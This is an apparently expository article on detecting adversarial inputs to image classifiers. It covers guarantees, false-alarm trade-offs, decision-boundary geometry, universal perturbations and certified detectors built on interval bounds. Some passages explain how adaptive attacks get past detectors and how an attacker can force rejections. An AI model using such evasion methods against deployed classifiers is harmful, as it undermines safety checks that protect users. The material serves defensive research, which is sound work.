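# Detecting adversarial inputs to neural networks: provable guarantees and sensitivity checks

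## What an adversarial input is and what detecting one means

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "stop sign". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn to do this from many example pictures. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a stated limit, so that the classifier gives it a different label from the original. The alteration is often too faint for a person to notice. A detector is a second rule that either accepts an input and lets the classifier's label stand, or rejects the input. After a rejection, a human moderator may review the upload, a door lock may require a second proof of identity, or a self-driving car may come to a safe stop.

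### Scores, margins and distances

As an example, a classifier labels pictures of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It computes a score of 3x₁ + x₂ for "cat", x₁ + 3x₂ for "dog" and a constant 1 for "bird", and the label is the class with the highest score. The picture (0.6, 0.5) scores 2.3 for cat, 2.1 for dog and 1 for bird, so its label is cat. Its margin, the predicted class's score minus the runner-up's, is 0.2.

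Darkening the first pixel by 0.06 and brightening the second by the same amount gives the picture (0.54, 0.56), which scores 2.18 for cat and 2.22 for dog, so the label changes to dog. This change moves the picture across the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the two highest scores tie. Here the boundary is the line x₁ = x₂, except in very dark pictures, where bird scores highest.

The size of the change depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, here 0.06. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(0.06² + 0.06²), or about 0.085. The perturbation radius ε is the largest change the attacker is assumed to make, measured in the norm the defender has chosen. An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.04 cannot change this image's label from cat to dog, because the nearest point on the boundary, (0.55, 0.55), is 0.05 away.

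The attack is easier on a picture with many pixels than on one with two. Suppose the picture has 10,000 pixels, half of them weighted like x₁ and half like x₂. Moving each pixel by 0.003 in its harmful direction shifts the margin by 60, although 0.003 is less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Moving each pixel by 0.003 in a random direction typically shifts the margin by only about 0.6, because the effects mostly cancel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that this kind of linear behaviour is the main reason neural networks are vulnerable.

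### Where the problem came from

The name dates from December 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues published *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change to an image, measured by ℓ2 distance, that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel in its valid range. Finding the smallest change exactly is hard, so they used an approximate search, which succeeded on every image they tried, for every network they studied.

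Their comparison with random noise matters most for detection. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced two small networks to zero accuracy on their training images. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused the same networks no errors. A network can therefore pass a test with random noise and still be easy to attack. Examples made for one network also fooled others, on anywhere from 2% to 87% of images. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) credits Biggio and colleagues with showing independently that an attacker could evade classifiers in this way, before the deep-learning work made the problem famous.

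Researchers have not fully agreed on a definition of an adversarial input. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) lists three in common use. Depending on the definition, an altered input is adversarial if the classifier's label for it differs from the label the classifier gave the original, from the original's true class, or from the altered input's true class. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) points out that, for image data, these definitions are equivalent if the classifier was right about the original and the alteration does not change what the picture shows. The first definition is the practical one for a detector because it refers only to the classifier's behaviour, so nobody has to know the true class of each input.

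Detecting an altered picture seemed easier than classifying it correctly, because a detector only has to flag the answer as unsafe, whereas a classifier has to recover the right answer despite the attack. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, pointed out that detection would often be enough, because a partly autonomous system could then hand control to a person. They trained a small network to tell original from altered images using the classifier's internal features. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, this detector was right more than 80% of the time against every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30% (guessing would score 50%). This was surprising because people could not see the changes. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, challenged the view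 that detection is easier, which he described as still prevailing.

### Three promises

Saying that a detector "detects adversarial inputs" can mean that it flags every altered input, every input whose label an alteration has changed, or the outputs of known attacks. Claims about detectors easily shift between these meanings, which differ greatly in what a detector must do to satisfy them.

No detector can flag every altered input and still accept every unaltered one. Suppose someone raises every pixel of a photograph by one brightness step. The resulting file could equally have come straight from a camera with a slightly longer exposure. The detector receives only the file, so it must either flag an unaltered photograph or miss an altered one. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) note in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detectors of unfamiliar data face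 the same problem, because error-free separation is impossible in general when the familiar and unfamiliar sources can produce the same inputs.

An inequality in the work of Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, puts a number on it. Let P be the distribution of honest inputs and Q the distribution of altered ones. For any detector,

share of Q rejected ≤ share of P rejected + TV(P, Q),

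where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one set of inputs. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. With a distance of 0.3, a detector that rejects 1% of honest inputs can flag at most 31% of altered ones, however cleverly someone designs it.

An adversarial example does not have to lie outside the set of natural inputs. Some researchers had proposed that it does, which would let a detector look for the departure. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on artificial data where the set of natural inputs is known exactly. The inputs were points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network had to say which sphere a point lay on. It made no errors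 on 20 million random points. The researchers then searched for errors by moving points along their own sphere, so that every altered point was still a possible natural input. On the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Photographs are not spheres, and the test cannot be repeated on them because nobody can write down the set of all natural photographs.

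Flagging every alteration would be a poor goal, because people often crop, compress and brighten pictures, and most of these edits don't change the label.

Flagging the outputs of known attacks is much easier but much less useful. A fixed attack program produces a distribution of images, and a defender who has collected enough of them can train a detector to recognise it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, observed that this works only if the attacker has to commit to an attack before the defender builds the detector. If the attack adapts to the defender's model, there is no fixed distribution to learn. Even when the attacker doesn't adapt, such detectors can fail on an unfamiliar attack. Metzen and colleagues trained a detector on a simple one-step attack, using ten classes of ImageNet, a larger photograph collection.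 It was right 89% of the time on that attack and 61% of the time on DeepFool, which moves an image step by step towards the nearest boundary.

The remaining inputs are those whose label has changed, and a detection guarantee should cover these. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define such a guarantee in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*: for every clean input x and every altered version x + δ, if the size of δ is at most ε and the classifier gives x + δ a different label from x, the detector rejects x + δ. A guaranteed detector is one for which this statement has been proved.

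This promise can still be kept when an honest picture and an altered one are identical, because it places no limit on false alarms. In the two-pixel classifier with an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, the picture (0.54, 0.56), labeled dog, lies 0.085 from the cat picture (0.6, 0.5), so the detector must reject it, even if an honest user submitted it as a picture of a real dog. The rule depends only on whether some input within ε has a different label, not on where the picture came from. A proof that no such input exists is a robustness certificate, and designers can use these certificates to build guaranteed detectors. The number of false alarms depends on how many honest inputs lie close to a decision boundary. In the example, the original cat picture is only about 0.07 from the boundary, so this rule would reject it as well.

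### Counting misses and false alarms

Two rates describe a detector's performance. The detection rate is the share of successful adversarial examples that it rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of unaltered inputs that it rejects. Metzen and colleagues counted only successful examples, meaning altered images that caused a misclassification, because otherwise an attacker could "fool" the detector by changing nothing.

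The detection rate is uninformative without the false alarm rate. A detector that rejects every input never misses an attack and satisfies the definition of a guaranteed detector, but its false alarm rate is 100%. Zhang and colleagues give this case as their reason for always reporting the two rates together. As ε grows, a real detector's false alarm rate can also rise a long way towards 100% while its guarantee still holds.

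Robust accuracy with detection is a single measure that counts a test input as a success only if the system accepts the clean version with the correct label and, for every change within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects the input. Plain robust accuracy is stricter about altered inputs and requires the correct label every time. A defence that rejects everything scores zero on robust accuracy with detection because it accepts no clean inputs. Tramèr, who states the measure as an error rate, explains that the condition on clean inputs is there to eliminate such defences.

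Suppose a test set has 1,000 images. The classifier labels 950 of them correctly, and the detector accepts 900 of those 950. For 60 of the 900, some change within ε produces a wrong label that the detector accepts. The robust accuracy with detection is then 840 out of 1,000, or 84%. With a guaranteed detector, no such changes would exist, and the robust accuracy would be 90%, the share of clean images that the system accepts and labels correctly. Without a guarantee, an evaluator has to search for those 60 images with an attack program. A weak program will miss some of them, so the resulting score is an upper limit on the robust accuracy.

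Robust accuracy with detection does not count rejecting an altered input as an error, however small the alteration. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) examined a defence called CCAT on MNIST with an ℓ∞ radius ε of 0.4. CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean test images and reached 75.50% robust accuracy with detection, but for 99.30% of the test images, a change of at most 0.02 could make it reject the image. An attacker able to alter the inputs could therefore make such a system reject almost everything without causing a wrong label. Chen and colleagues propose counting rejections as errors when the change is below a chosen fraction of ε, which seems right for any application where rejections have serious consequences.

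A guarantee of no misses does not limit false alarms. CTT, an earlier detector by Shumailov and colleagues, has the opposite guarantee. It provably does not flag clean inputs, but it may let attacks through. Zhang and colleagues call each of these guarantees one-sided. A detector that accepts everything would also guarantee no false alarms, but it would be useless. Which guarantee is preferable depends on which error does more harm, and a claim of "certified detection" needs close reading because it could refer to either. Both guarantees can hold at once only if no two clean inputs with different labels lie within ε of each other. Otherwise, an attacker can turn one into the other, and the detector must either reject a clean input or accept an attack.

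### What the attacker knows

In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) sort attackers by what they know about the detector. An attacker with zero knowledge has the classifier but doesn't know that a detector exists. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the type of detector and the features it uses, but doesn't have its parameters or training data. An attacker with perfect knowledge has these too, and can attack the classifier and detector together. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the detector to change the classifier's label while getting the detector to accept the input.

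Testers assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge because a detector can fail once an attack takes it into account. Real attackers may know less, since Metzen and colleagues remark that a deployed system often shows its users the classifier's answers but keeps the detector's output internal. When they let the attack follow the detector's gradients as well as the classifier's, the accuracy of their original detector fell close to chance at some settings, while the classifier was right on fewer than 30% of the images. Retraining the detector against this attack brought its accuracy on the same attack back above 70%. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten detection methods they studied.

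Knowledge of this kind doesn't help an attacker against a guaranteed detector inside ε, since the proof covers every label-changing input there, including any that an adaptive attack would find. The attacker can still use inputs that the guarantee doesn't cover. A certificate shows that a label is stable, but as Brau and colleagues stress, a stable label can still be wrong. An attacker can therefore look for an ordinary picture that the classifier already gets wrong and submit it repeatedly, a tactic that Goldwasser and colleagues simulated with handwritten letters. The attacker can also make changes larger than ε. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a stop sign that has been knocked flat, an attack that requires no knowledge of machine learning.

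## What is known about the shape of decision boundaries

A detector with a provable guarantee raises false alarms on clean images close to a decision boundary, so its usefulness depends on where the boundaries lie. Heuristic detectors also depend on the boundaries, because they look for differences between the network's scores around adversarial inputs and those around clean ones. Researchers cannot plot a boundary in a space with one dimension per pixel value, so they measure its distance from inputs, estimate its curvature, and test whether inputs that share a label form a single region.

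### Distance to a flat boundary

The simplest model of a boundary near an image is a flat sheet. Suppose the image is at ℓ2 distance d from the sheet, and someone adds Gaussian noise, drawing a separate change for every pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The noise changes the label only if it moves the image by more than d in the direction perpendicular to the sheet. Call the unit vector in that direction w. The movement along w is the sum of the individual changes, each multiplied by the matching entry of w. The squares of those entries add up to 1, so the sum also follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The share of noisy copies that get a wrong label is therefore

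μ = 1 − Φ(d/σ), which gives d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. For noise of 0.1 per pixel value and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, and the boundary is about 0.23 away.

The noise is much longer than the distance to the boundary, which does not depend on the number of pixel values, n. The squared length of the noise averages nσ², so its typical length is σ√n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, which gives a length of about 39 when σ = 0.1.

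| Input | Pixel values | Distance to boundary | Length of noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three values | 3 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 0.23 | 5.5 | 24 |
| 224 by 224 colour image | 150,528 | 0.23 | 39 | 167 |

A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over the largest image, alters each value by 0.0006, less than a sixth of one brightness step. The boundary moves away only slowly as accuracy on noisy images improves. Reducing the error rate by a factor of 10,000, to one in a million, only about doubles the distance, to 0.48.

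Real boundaries are not flat. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues tested how well the flat-boundary formula holds for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases the network's loss. For most images, the distance to the nearest error was close to the formula's prediction. The largest departure came from a network trained on adversarial examples, whose nearest errors were further away than predicted.

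It would be a mistake to use the formula's estimate as a safe radius. With noise of 0.08 per value, the network labelled 0.1% of copies of one panda photograph "miniature poodle". That puts the nearest poodle error about 0.25 away, and a search found one at 0.19. But a search for any wrong label found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the estimated distance, where the network's answer changed to "indri", a kind of lemur.

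A flat boundary is also the most favourable shape in the sense that, for a given error rate on noisy copies of an image, it maximises the median distance from a copy to the nearest error. If the copies are made by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and a share μ of them, less than half, are errors, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that this median distance is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A set of errors with a flat edge reaches this limit. The bound holds for every classifier, but it applies to noisy copies, not the clean image. A similar result for ordinary images needs an assumption about how those images are distributed.

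### Distributions on which nearby errors are unavoidable

Gilmer and colleagues proved a result of this kind for their two concentric spheres. For any classifier that is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most on the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√n.

The proof starts from the arrangement of errors that is furthest, on average, from random points on the sphere. This arrangement is a cap, the piece of a sphere that a flat cut removes. In n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point on the sphere is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√n. Almost all points are therefore close to the equator, and a cap holding 1% of the surface must extend to within about 2.33/√n of it. In 500 dimensions, this distance is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and about 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million. The network that made no errors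 on 20 million random points had an average distance of 0.18, which is consistent with this limit.

Networks of three different designs, one with eight layers and 29 million parameters, came close to the limit. On this data, therefore, a network can move its errors substantially further away only by making fewer of them. The theorem does not apply to a classifier with no errors, and one of the simpler networks learned a perfect boundary from 50 million training points.

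Most errors on the spheres are close to a point that the network classifies correctly, whether an attacker searched for them or they occurred by chance. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples on such data have no characteristic that a detector could use to identify tampering.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a theorem that covers even perfect classifiers. They treat an image as a point in a cube, with each pixel value between 0 and 1, and make two assumptions about a class c. The probability density of its images never exceeds some finite number U, and the classifier gives the label c to no more than half of the cube. A random image from the class is then either misclassified already or within ℓ2 distance ε of an input with a different label, with probability at least

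1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) restates the result in this form. If the images of the class are spread uniformly over the cube, U is 1, and a radius of 1 gives a probability of 99.3%. Two random points in the cube of 224 by 224 colour images are typically about 158 apart, so a change of length 1 is tiny.

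The result depends strongly on U. If the class instead fills a smaller cube, with each pixel value limited to half of its range, the density is 2 to the power 150,528, and the formula gives a probability above zero only when ε exceeds about 182. That is more than the typical distance between two random points in the whole cube, so the theorem no longer implies anything about small changes.

The theorem is also weak for the ℓ∞ norm. At a radius of 8/255, which many tests on CIFAR-10 use, its lower bound on the probability is negative even for a uniformly spread class, and therefore uninformative.

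For a detector, the requirement that every input gets a label matters more. Shafahi and colleagues point out that a classifier that can output "don't know" might label only a small part of the cube, and could then avoid adversarial examples even where the other assumptions hold. A classifier with a detector is such a system, but an attacker can still force rejections by pushing images into the "don't know" region.

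Other theorems make assumptions about the network instead of the images. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), for instance, uses a similar geometric argument for convolutional networks (the standard design for images) with random weights. Such results do not automatically hold for trained networks.

### Whether real images meet the assumptions

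There is good evidence that photographs are not spread out in the way these theorems need. Gilmer and colleagues themselves constructed a counterexample for handwritten digits, a set of inputs that contains 1% of MNIST digits and whose average distance from a random digit is 6.59. A convolutional network that they trained made errors on fewer digits, 0.7%, but the average distance from a random digit to an error was only 1.3. The distribution of digits therefore doesn't force errors to be as close as the network's were.

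*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) developed this idea into a general method, and *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) improved it. The method searches for a set that contains a chosen share of the images and has as few images as possible within ε of it. A classifier that made all its errors inside that set would be robust on every image farther than ε from it. For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, Prescott and colleagues found that the distribution of images would allow more than 93% robustness, up from the previous estimate of about 82%. The robustness of trained classifiers was far below both figures.

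Prescott and colleagues did not build a classifier that reaches 93%, and training may never find one. Their calculation also ignores each image's label, and *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that any such limit must take labels into account. The estimate is more useful as evidence against blaming the geometry of the data for poor robustness than as a forecast of how robust classifiers can become.

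A large number of pixels is also not enough to make a problem hard. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. They proved that the best possible classifier for the enlarged digits is exactly as hard to fool as the best one for the originals, provided that ε grows by a factor of b, as the Euclidean distances between images do. Ordinary training still produced classifiers that were far easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which suggests a weakness in training. They also compared 56 by 56 pixel digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same number of values. The photographs were much easier to attack, which they attribute partly to the photographs' greater variety, which spreads each class over more of the cube and so lowers U.

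*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist when the data concentrate on subsets of small volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then tested whether real images concentrate in this way by shrinking high-resolution photographs to a range of sizes. As the number of pixels rose, the share of the cube's volume that each class occupied fell exponentially. This violates the assumption about U and brings the data closer to the conditions under which robustness is possible.

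Attacks became easier as resolution rose, both on ordinary networks and on networks designed for robustness. Forcing a particular wrong label took only a little more distortion than forcing any wrong label, and this gap also narrowed as resolution rose. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry, the data, the design of the networks or some combination of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, says the sphere theorem probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. So these theorems don't rule out a classifier whose boundaries stay well away from most photographs, but they don't help in finding one either.

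### Curvature

The shape of a decision boundary can reveal that an attacker has pushed an input across it only if the boundary is curved, because a flat boundary looks the same from both sides. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) measured this curvature and built a detector that uses the difference between the two sides.

Let F(z) be the score of a neighbouring class minus the score of the image's own class, so that the boundary between the two is the set where F is zero. At a point z on the boundary, choose a direction v that runs along it. The normal curvature in that direction is

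κ(z, v) = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇F(z)‖),

where ∇F is the gradient of F, H is the matrix of its second derivatives and ‖·‖ is the ℓ2 length. If the image's class fills a disc of radius R, for example, then F can be ‖x‖² − R². In that case vᵀHv is 2‖v‖², the gradient has length 2R, and the curvature is 1/R. A positive value means that the boundary bends round the image, and a negative value means that it bends away. Zero is flat.

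Fawzi and colleagues took 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images and two small convolutional networks, LeNet and Network in Network. For each image they located the nearest boundary point and computed the curvature there along a full set of perpendicular directions. Most of the values were close to zero, so the boundary was almost flat in most directions. A few directions had substantial curvature of either sign, with a bias towards negative values. Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, read this bias as a sign that class regions are far from convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of a region can leave it. (The headings of one table in Fawzi and colleagues' paper have the signs the other way round, but the paper's text and its detection algorithm both treat negative curvature as the mark of an unaltered image.)

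The curved directions were largely the same for different images. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved directions from 100 training images and tested them on other images. At the boundary points for these new images, the boundary was much more curved along the shared directions than along random ones.

They then measured how much of a perturbation lies within the 200 leading shared directions for LeNet. A random perturbation should have about √(200/3,072), or 0.26, of its length there, and the measured value for random noise was 0.25. For adversarial perturbations it was 0.64, which means about 41% of their squared length lay in 6.5% of the available directions. Network in Network gave similar values, 0.60 for adversarial perturbations and 0.25 for random noise. Noise restricted to the shared directions also changed many more labels than noise of equal length outside them.

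This regularity is strong, but more than half of the squared length of a typical adversarial perturbation lies outside the shared directions. A detector that measured only those directions would therefore miss most of the perturbation.

Many networks compute scores that are piecewise linear in the input, so the exact second derivatives are zero except where two linear pieces meet. Measured curvature therefore describes how the boundary turns over a finite step, and its value depends on that step. The networks measured are also small and old by current standards, so it is uncertain whether the same pattern holds in modern ones.

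Recent work has not settled how curved decision boundaries are. In *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) measured the boundary's surface area and mentioned curvature only as a possible future use of their method. They sampled points at random and used a fast one-step attack to test whether a boundary lay within a short distance of each. This let them estimate the volume of a thin layer around the boundary, which is proportional to the boundary's area. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), convolutional networks with less boundary area were more accurate. The pattern was less stable for fully connected networks, whose design does not take into account how an image's pixels are arranged.

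A guaranteed detector has to reject the inputs inside the layer that Burfitt and colleagues measure. They can underestimate the layer's volume because their attack can miss a boundary, particularly far from the training data, where the gradients are often close to zero.

To study the surroundings of a point, Bell and colleagues added noise to it and measured its persistence, the largest noise level up to which at least a chosen share of noisy copies, usually 70%, keep the point's label. On MNIST and ImageNet, adversarial examples had much lower persistence than natural images. A flat boundary would also produce low persistence, so low persistence alone isn't evidence of curvature. For a point at distance t from a flat boundary, the 70% level is reached at noise of about 1.9t, so an adversarial example that has barely crossed the boundary must have low persistence. Bell and colleagues also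 measured the angles at which lines between images cross the boundary, and concluded that high dimension is not the only cause of networks' vulnerability.

### One perturbation for many images

Shared curvature can explain universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is a single small change that alters the label a network gives to most images, so an attacker can compute it once and add it to every picture.

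Suppose an image lies 0.2 from a boundary that curves around it in a circle of radius 1. The image is then 0.8 from the centre, so a step at right angles to the shortest route reaches the boundary after √(1² − 0.8²) = 0.6, in either direction. If the boundary were flat, the same step would run parallel to it and never cross it. If the boundaries near many images curve around them along one common direction, a single step in that direction changes all their labels, even though the shortest route to the boundary differs between images.

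Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, first worked out what would follow if decision boundaries were flat. If the shortest routes from nearly all images to the boundary lie close to a common subspace of m dimensions, an attacker can change most labels by either adding or subtracting a single universal perturbation. Its length is on the order of √m times the distance to the boundary, compared with √n for random noise, where n is the number of input dimensions. For a linear classifier with L classes, m is at most L − 1, so the perturbation is small. In deep networks, the shortest routes span many more dimensions than there are classes, so the flat model predicts universal perturbations much larger than those attackers find.

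They then proved a second theorem, for boundaries that bend round most images along most directions of a shared subspace. A random vector from that subspace is then a universal perturbation, and when the subspace has many dimensions, the length the vector needs falls roughly as one over the square root of the curvature. This is compatible with the negative bias that Fawzi and colleagues found, because the average curvature over all directions can be negative while the curvature along a few shared directions is strongly positive.

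To test the theorem, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated the subspace for LeNet from 100 CIFAR-10 training images and drew random vectors from it, each one fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool the network on most images. These vectors changed the labels of nearly 85% of new images. An earlier search algorithm had a similar success rate but needed at least 2,000 training images. Vectors from the subspace of shortest routes changed fewer labels, which supports the curvature explanation over the flat model.

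Vectors from the curved subspace have little in common with each other, so a defender who has collected some universal perturbations cannot expect to recognise the next one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say this is also why retraining a network on such perturbations has limited benefit. The subspaces of different networks also overlap. The decision boundaries of the ImageNet network VGG-16 were usually positively curved along directions computed on another ImageNet network, CaffeNet, which may be why universal perturbations often work on networks that the attacker never examined.

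### Connected regions with a boundary nearby

Experiments suggest that each class forms a connected region rather than many small islands, even though labels are easy to change. Fawzi and colleagues took pairs of ImageNet inputs that CaffeNet labeled the same and looked for a path between them along which the label never changed. Their algorithm first tries a straight line. If the line leaves the region, the algorithm moves the line's midpoint back into the region by the smallest change it can find, then repeats the process on each half.

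Researchers tested 1,000 pairs of images from the same predicted class in each of three settings. In the first, both were ordinary validation images. In the second, one was an image of something else that an attack had pushed into the class, and in the third, one was a random pattern pushed into the class the same way. An algorithm found a path within the class between the images in every pair, so even adversarial examples appeared to belong to the same region as genuine members. The regions were not convex. A random mixture of two images from a class kept the label about 80% of the time, but a mixture of five or more usually lost it.

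A connected region can still have a hole through it, as a ring does. A loop around the ring's hole cannot shrink to a point without leaving the ring. A connected region is simply connected if every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the region, or equivalently, if every loop is the edge of some surface that stays inside the region.

Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, looked for such surfaces. They joined four images with the same label into a loop and stretched a mesh of four-sided patches across it. Where a patch contained a wrong label, their program divided it into four and moved any wrongly labeled new corner back into the region. It accepted a patch once every point in a sample grid inside it had the right label, or once the patch was very small and its four corners had the right label.

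The program filled all 6,000 loops, 1,000 in each of six ImageNet networks. The networks included both convolutional networks and transformers, a more recent design. The effort required varied widely between networks. The first, undivided patch was enough for 41.5% of loops in Swin-T but only 6.5% in DenseNet-121.

Training seems to affect whether the program can fill a loop. With CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it filled all 2,000 loops in trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in untrained ones. Its failure to fill the other 643 doesn't prove that they have no filling. The comparison is also imperfect because an untrained network gives nearly every image the same label, so Swaminathan and Akgün had to subtract each class's average score to get a usable variety of regions.

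These findings are consistent with a boundary close to every image. A strip 0.4 wide and 1,000 long is connected, convex and free of holes, yet every point in it is within 0.2 of an edge. Similarly, an input to an image classifier can move freely in thousands of directions, while the boundary is close in a few others. In LeNet, the difference between two random images had only 0.10 of its length in the 200 sensitive directions, less than random noise has. A path from one image to another therefore runs mostly in directions where the input can move freely.

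The experiments also check only a finite number of points, so the loop-filling program could miss a small hole. Swaminathan and Akgün tested this by running it on an artificial region with a loop around a known hole. They measured size as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, in brightness steps, and the program accepted patches up to half a step across. It correctly left the loop unresolved when the hole's radius was half a step or more, but it missed the hole and reported a filling when the radius was a quarter of a step or less.

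A change of half a brightness step in each of 150,528 pixel values has an ℓ2 length of about 0.76. That is more than three times the distance to the boundary in the flat example, so an adversarial example could easily lie inside an accepted patch. When Swaminathan and Akgün sampled two of the filled surfaces more densely, 6 of 8,450 points had the wrong label, and all six were inside patches that the program had accepted because of their size.

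A finer mesh would not solve this problem, because paths and loops can go around small enclosed pockets. In three or more dimensions, removing a ball from a connected space leaves the rest connected, and any loop that could be shrunk to a point before still can be. A class region could therefore pass both tests and still have a pocket with another label beside every image. Ruling out such a pocket near a particular image requires a proof that covers every point within ε of it.

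## Building a detector from a proof of robustness

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, used robustness certificates to build a detector. The detector computes the classifier's label for an input, then tries to prove that no change to the input within ε would alter that label. It accepts the input if the proof succeeds and rejects it otherwise.

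### Why the rule cannot miss

Let f be the classifier, x the original input and x′ the input that the system receives, and suppose x′ is within ε of x. If the detector accepts x′, it has a proof that f gives the same label to every point within ε of x′. Distance is the same in both directions, so x is one of those points, and f(x) = f(x′). The detector therefore rejects every input within ε of x that f labels differently from x.

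The rule guarantees only that an accepted input gets the same label as the original, and that label may be wrong. The certified radius has to be the full ε. A radius of ε/2 is enough only if the original would pass the same test, because the two certified regions then share a point and must have the same label.

A proof attempt can fail because some input within ε has a different label, or because the method is too weak to show that none does. The detector rejects the input in both cases, so a weak method causes false alarms but no missed adversarial inputs. For the same reason, a designer can stop a slow proof attempt after a time limit and count it as a failure. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certification methods, calls a method complete if it fails only when a label-changing input exists, and incomplete otherwise.

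### Interval bounds

Most certificates put a lower bound on the margin, which is the predicted class's score minus the highest other score. If the margin stays positive at all points within ε of the input, the label cannot change within that distance. The smallest margin is hard to calculate because a network computes its scores in many layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and most units then apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

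Interval bound propagation is the simplest method. It starts with a range for each input value, from ε below the received value to ε above it, and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. To find the lowest possible weighted sum, it takes the low end of each range with a positive weight and the high end of each range with a negative weight. The highest sum uses the opposite ends. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of the range with zero.

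As an example, a network has two inputs, which can be any real numbers, and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

There are two classes, and the margin is h₁ − h₂. For the input (1.0, 0.2), h₁ is 0.8 and h₂ is 0.2, so the margin is 0.6.

With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, x₁ is between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.3. That puts h₁ between 0.6 and 1.0, and h₂ between 0 and 0.4. The margin is at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the detector accepts the input.

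With a radius of 0.2, h₁ can be as low as 0.4 and h₂ as high as 0.6. The bound is −0.2, and the detector rejects the input. This is a false alarm. When both units are positive, the margin simplifies to

(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 1 − 2x₂,

and since x₂ is at most 0.4, this is never below 0.2. When h₂ is zero, the margin is at least 0.6. The interval bound is too low because it combines the value of h₁ at x₁ = 0.8 with the value of h₂ at x₁ = 1.2, and x₁ cannot have both values at once.

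With a radius of 0.4, x₂ can reach 0.6, and the true minimum is −0.2. The detector has to reject the received input because it could be an altered version of (1.0, 0.6), which has the other label.

Interval bounds take little compute, because they need only two numbers for each unit instead of one. They are also the loosest of the common methods for bounding a network layer by layer, and the ranges tend to widen with every layer. On a deep network trained without these bounds in mind, they are usually too loose to certify anything useful.

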